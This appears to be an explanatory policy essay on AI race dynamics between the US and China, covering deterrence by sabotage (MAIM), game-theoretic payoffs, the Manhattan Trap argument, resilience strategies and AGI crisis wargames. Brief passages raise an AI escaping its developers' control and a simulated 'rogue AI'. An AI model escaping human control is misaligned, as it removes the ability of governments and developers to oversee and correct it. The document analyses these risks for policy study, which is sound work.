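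Governments will act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, fear of one could lead a government to attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. It describes the opposite mistake as well, in which a state confidently enters a confrontation, unaware that a hidden cyberattack has already compromised its systems.

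### Why a threat of sabotage may be unstable

Under nuclear deterrence, a superpower whose missiles could survive a surprise attack could retaliate afterwards, so it had no need to strike on a suspicion. Mazarr points out that under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. MAIM therefore looks worse for crisis stability than mutual assured destruction.

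Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had already criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025). They expected rivals to study each other's projects with an intensity close to paranoia and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If each monthly intelligence report had a 5% chance of wrongly placing a harmless project over the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm over two years would be 71%. This treats the reports as independent, although analysts who make a mistake one month often repeat it the next. A government could ask for a second report before acting, unless it feared that it would lose its last chance by waiting.

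This is one reason to want the uncertain period to be short. With the same reports, the chance of a false alarm over six months is 26%. Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the collection, argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have achieved, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that a fast race makes developers neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as much as speed, because a fast, secret race would leave less time to check alarms. Anthropic's redactions of METR's work show how hard transparency is to get.

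A developer that takes the threat seriously may also hurry. Mazarr notes that if it reaches superintelligence before the attack comes, it may be able to prevent the attack. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that because the winner takes everything, each side will release an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from getting there first, even though both know the risk is high.

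The game described earlier partly supports this. If a developer thinks coming second would be worth −1 instead of 0, it should race against a racing rival whenever the danger is below 50%, up from 20%. But when the danger is above 16.7%, each developer would still do better to pause if it were sure the other would, assuming a pause leaves them level. The Lowy piece is right that fear of losing can make people accept terrible risks, but wrong that racing is then their only rational choice.

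Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, reaches a different result from Hendrycks and his colleagues. Root models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma over sabotage. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. A simple example with invented payoffs shows the structure:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
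|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 4 each | US 0, China 5 |
| US sabotages | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

Under MAIM, the expectation of sabotage deters states from bidding for dominance, so in the ideal case nobody attacks. In Root's game, sabotage happens even to countries that show restraint, so they have no reason to hold back. To deter a rival, a state therefore has to convince it that its projects will be safe if it shows restraint.

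Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition usually helps players cooperate in the textbook game, where they can punish a betrayal later. One plausible explanation is that an early lead in AI grows, so the victim of the first betrayal may never catch up enough to punish it. The prospects for cooperation improve when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These dangers could make cooperation worthwhile, but that depends on both countries recognising them.

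### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument what supporters of such a race assume, and conclude that it would be extremely dangerous. Their reasoning runs as follows:

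1. A race for superintelligence makes sense only if the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and governments know this.
2. Such an advantage requires a very rapid leap in military power. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could keep up or interfere. The AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
3. A rival that understands all this will see the project as a threat to its existence and may attack before it is complete.

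They find three cases in which the rival would not attack: it does not understand what superintelligence means, does not know about the project, or thinks it can win the race. The first contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The second is unlikely because such a project would need so much computing power. In the third, the race is close, so the country that started it cannot count on victory.

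The argument is effective against someone who wants to race because they expect the winner to dominate. It is weaker against someone who wants a lead in AI for ordinary economic reasons, though Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument also relies on the rival believing that a limited attack would stay limited. If the rival sees a 30% chance of the loss of 100, but thinks an attack carries a 40% chance of an equally bad nuclear war, it would do better to wait.

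Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers, which remain even if nobody attacks. A country could lose control of its AI, which is assumed to be stronger than any army. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could dominate their own country too, which would defeat the purpose of a race to protect democracy.

They conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma," another name for an assurance game. A shorter version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), argues that verification would not have to be perfect, because countries will tolerate more uncertainty when racing is more dangerous. Likewise, in the version of the earlier game where one racer creates the full danger, a developer that puts the danger at 18% needs 91% confidence in its rival before pausing, while one that puts it at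 30% needs 47%.

It is less clear whether governments could achieve even imperfect verification. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from ordinary AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue almost the opposite about AI in general, which they place in a "dead zone" for arms control. They say its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. By late 2026 the evidence favoured Vaynman and Volpe, because Anthropic, whose models were helping to build their own successors, was also selling AI to ordinary businesses.

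### Restraint and resilience

Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. A country can protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more rewarding for the rival. In the example where sabotage costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, they might work like this:

| What the developer does | What changes for the rival | Sabotage pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 20% |
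| Protects its project | Sabotage removes only 60% of the danger | 33% |
| Threatens to retaliate | Sabotage costs 40 | 40% |
| Offers to share technology | Sabotage also forfeits benefits worth 15 | 35% |

In each of the last three rows, a rival that sees a 30% chance of loss leaves the project alone. Threats of retaliation are weaker when the victim can't tell who attacked. Secrecy also weakens MAIM. If a developer mistakes sabotage for a technical fault, its project is delayed but it learns nothing about the limit. If it mistakes a fault for sabotage, it may retaliate against a country that did nothing. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could help if each government believed the other's messages.

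Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, relies mostly on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would learn as much as it could about the other's progress and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Above all, they would make their societies, infrastructure and AI systems harder to damage. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

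A supporter of MAIM could answer that protecting AI projects would be a mistake if one of them could lead to dominance, because it would take away the rival's only means of stopping it. McNamara objected to missile defences for a similar reason. But resilience can also mean protecting the country that is afraid. If better cyber defences and more secure nuclear forces cut its possible loss from 100 to 50, sabotage would be worthwhile only above 40%, even if the rival's project stayed exposed. These measures would be useful whether Fearon or Hendrycks is right about dominance, so they seem a better place to start.

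*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The paper is only partly independent support for Mazarr, because Mueller was one of his co-authors on the first reply to MAIM.

### Wargames about approaching AGI

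There are no records of a real crisis over superintelligence, so researchers use role-playing games to simulate one. Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024) describe *Intelligence Rising*, a game they help to run, in which four teams typically represent technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that a race usually emerges between the companies, which emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The developers said their concern about this had grown over time.

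In RAND's Day After AGI series, players act as members of the Principals Committee, a meeting of senior American national security officials, just after an AI crisis has begun. An organiser playing the national security adviser asks them what the crisis means and what the president should do. The players come from government, research and industry. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. He counts more than 1,400 player-hours in total, which works out at 13 or 14 people a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of sessions has since reached the hundreds.

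*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of these exercises, called Two Moonshots. Players who saw AGI as a prize for whoever came first recommended a more aggressive response. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. The 30% and 5% example depends on these same beliefs. But players who already favoured aggression may have adopted the belief that justified it, as Jervis suspected of the Finns.

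RAND has also developed Breakwater, a game about how the AI rivalry between the United States and China might become unstable. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which RAND published in 2026, gives an overview of the game and some initial observations.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game in which about a dozen people played roles that included the US president, a rogue AI and the entire AI safety community. The game left out the hardest question by assuming that superhuman AI would arrive by the end of 2027. Real leaders would first have to decide whether to believe this, and their standards of evidence would matter most at that point. An exercise in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* was more realistic in this respect. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control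 at an American laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese AGI, and had to decide what to do while the facts were still uncertain.

Games like these can show that a misunderstanding is possible and how it might develop. One clear example is enough for that, so Swaine's simulation is persuasive on this point. But such games can't show how often real leaders would make the same mistake. If four out of ten games ended in an attack, the true rate for such games could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The players also know that nobody will die, and most have never held the offices they are pretending to hold. An exercise that simulates only an American meeting also can't show how Chinese leaders would interpret the decisions made there.

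League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players in a game about two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. They wrote in War on the Rocks that most games that claim to be analytic have too few runs and too few controls. AI players help because they can play far more games than people can. But the extra runs produce better evidence about those AI models, not necessarily about presidents.

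Organisers could learn more about sabotage by asking each team, before anyone moves, how likely it thinks dominance is and what estimate it expects from the other team. They would then show half the teams the other side's actual answer. If those teams attacked less often than the rest, clearer communication might prevent some real attacks. If they attacked just as often, the cause would be the players' beliefs about AI, and sharing those beliefs with a rival would not be enough to prevent attacks.
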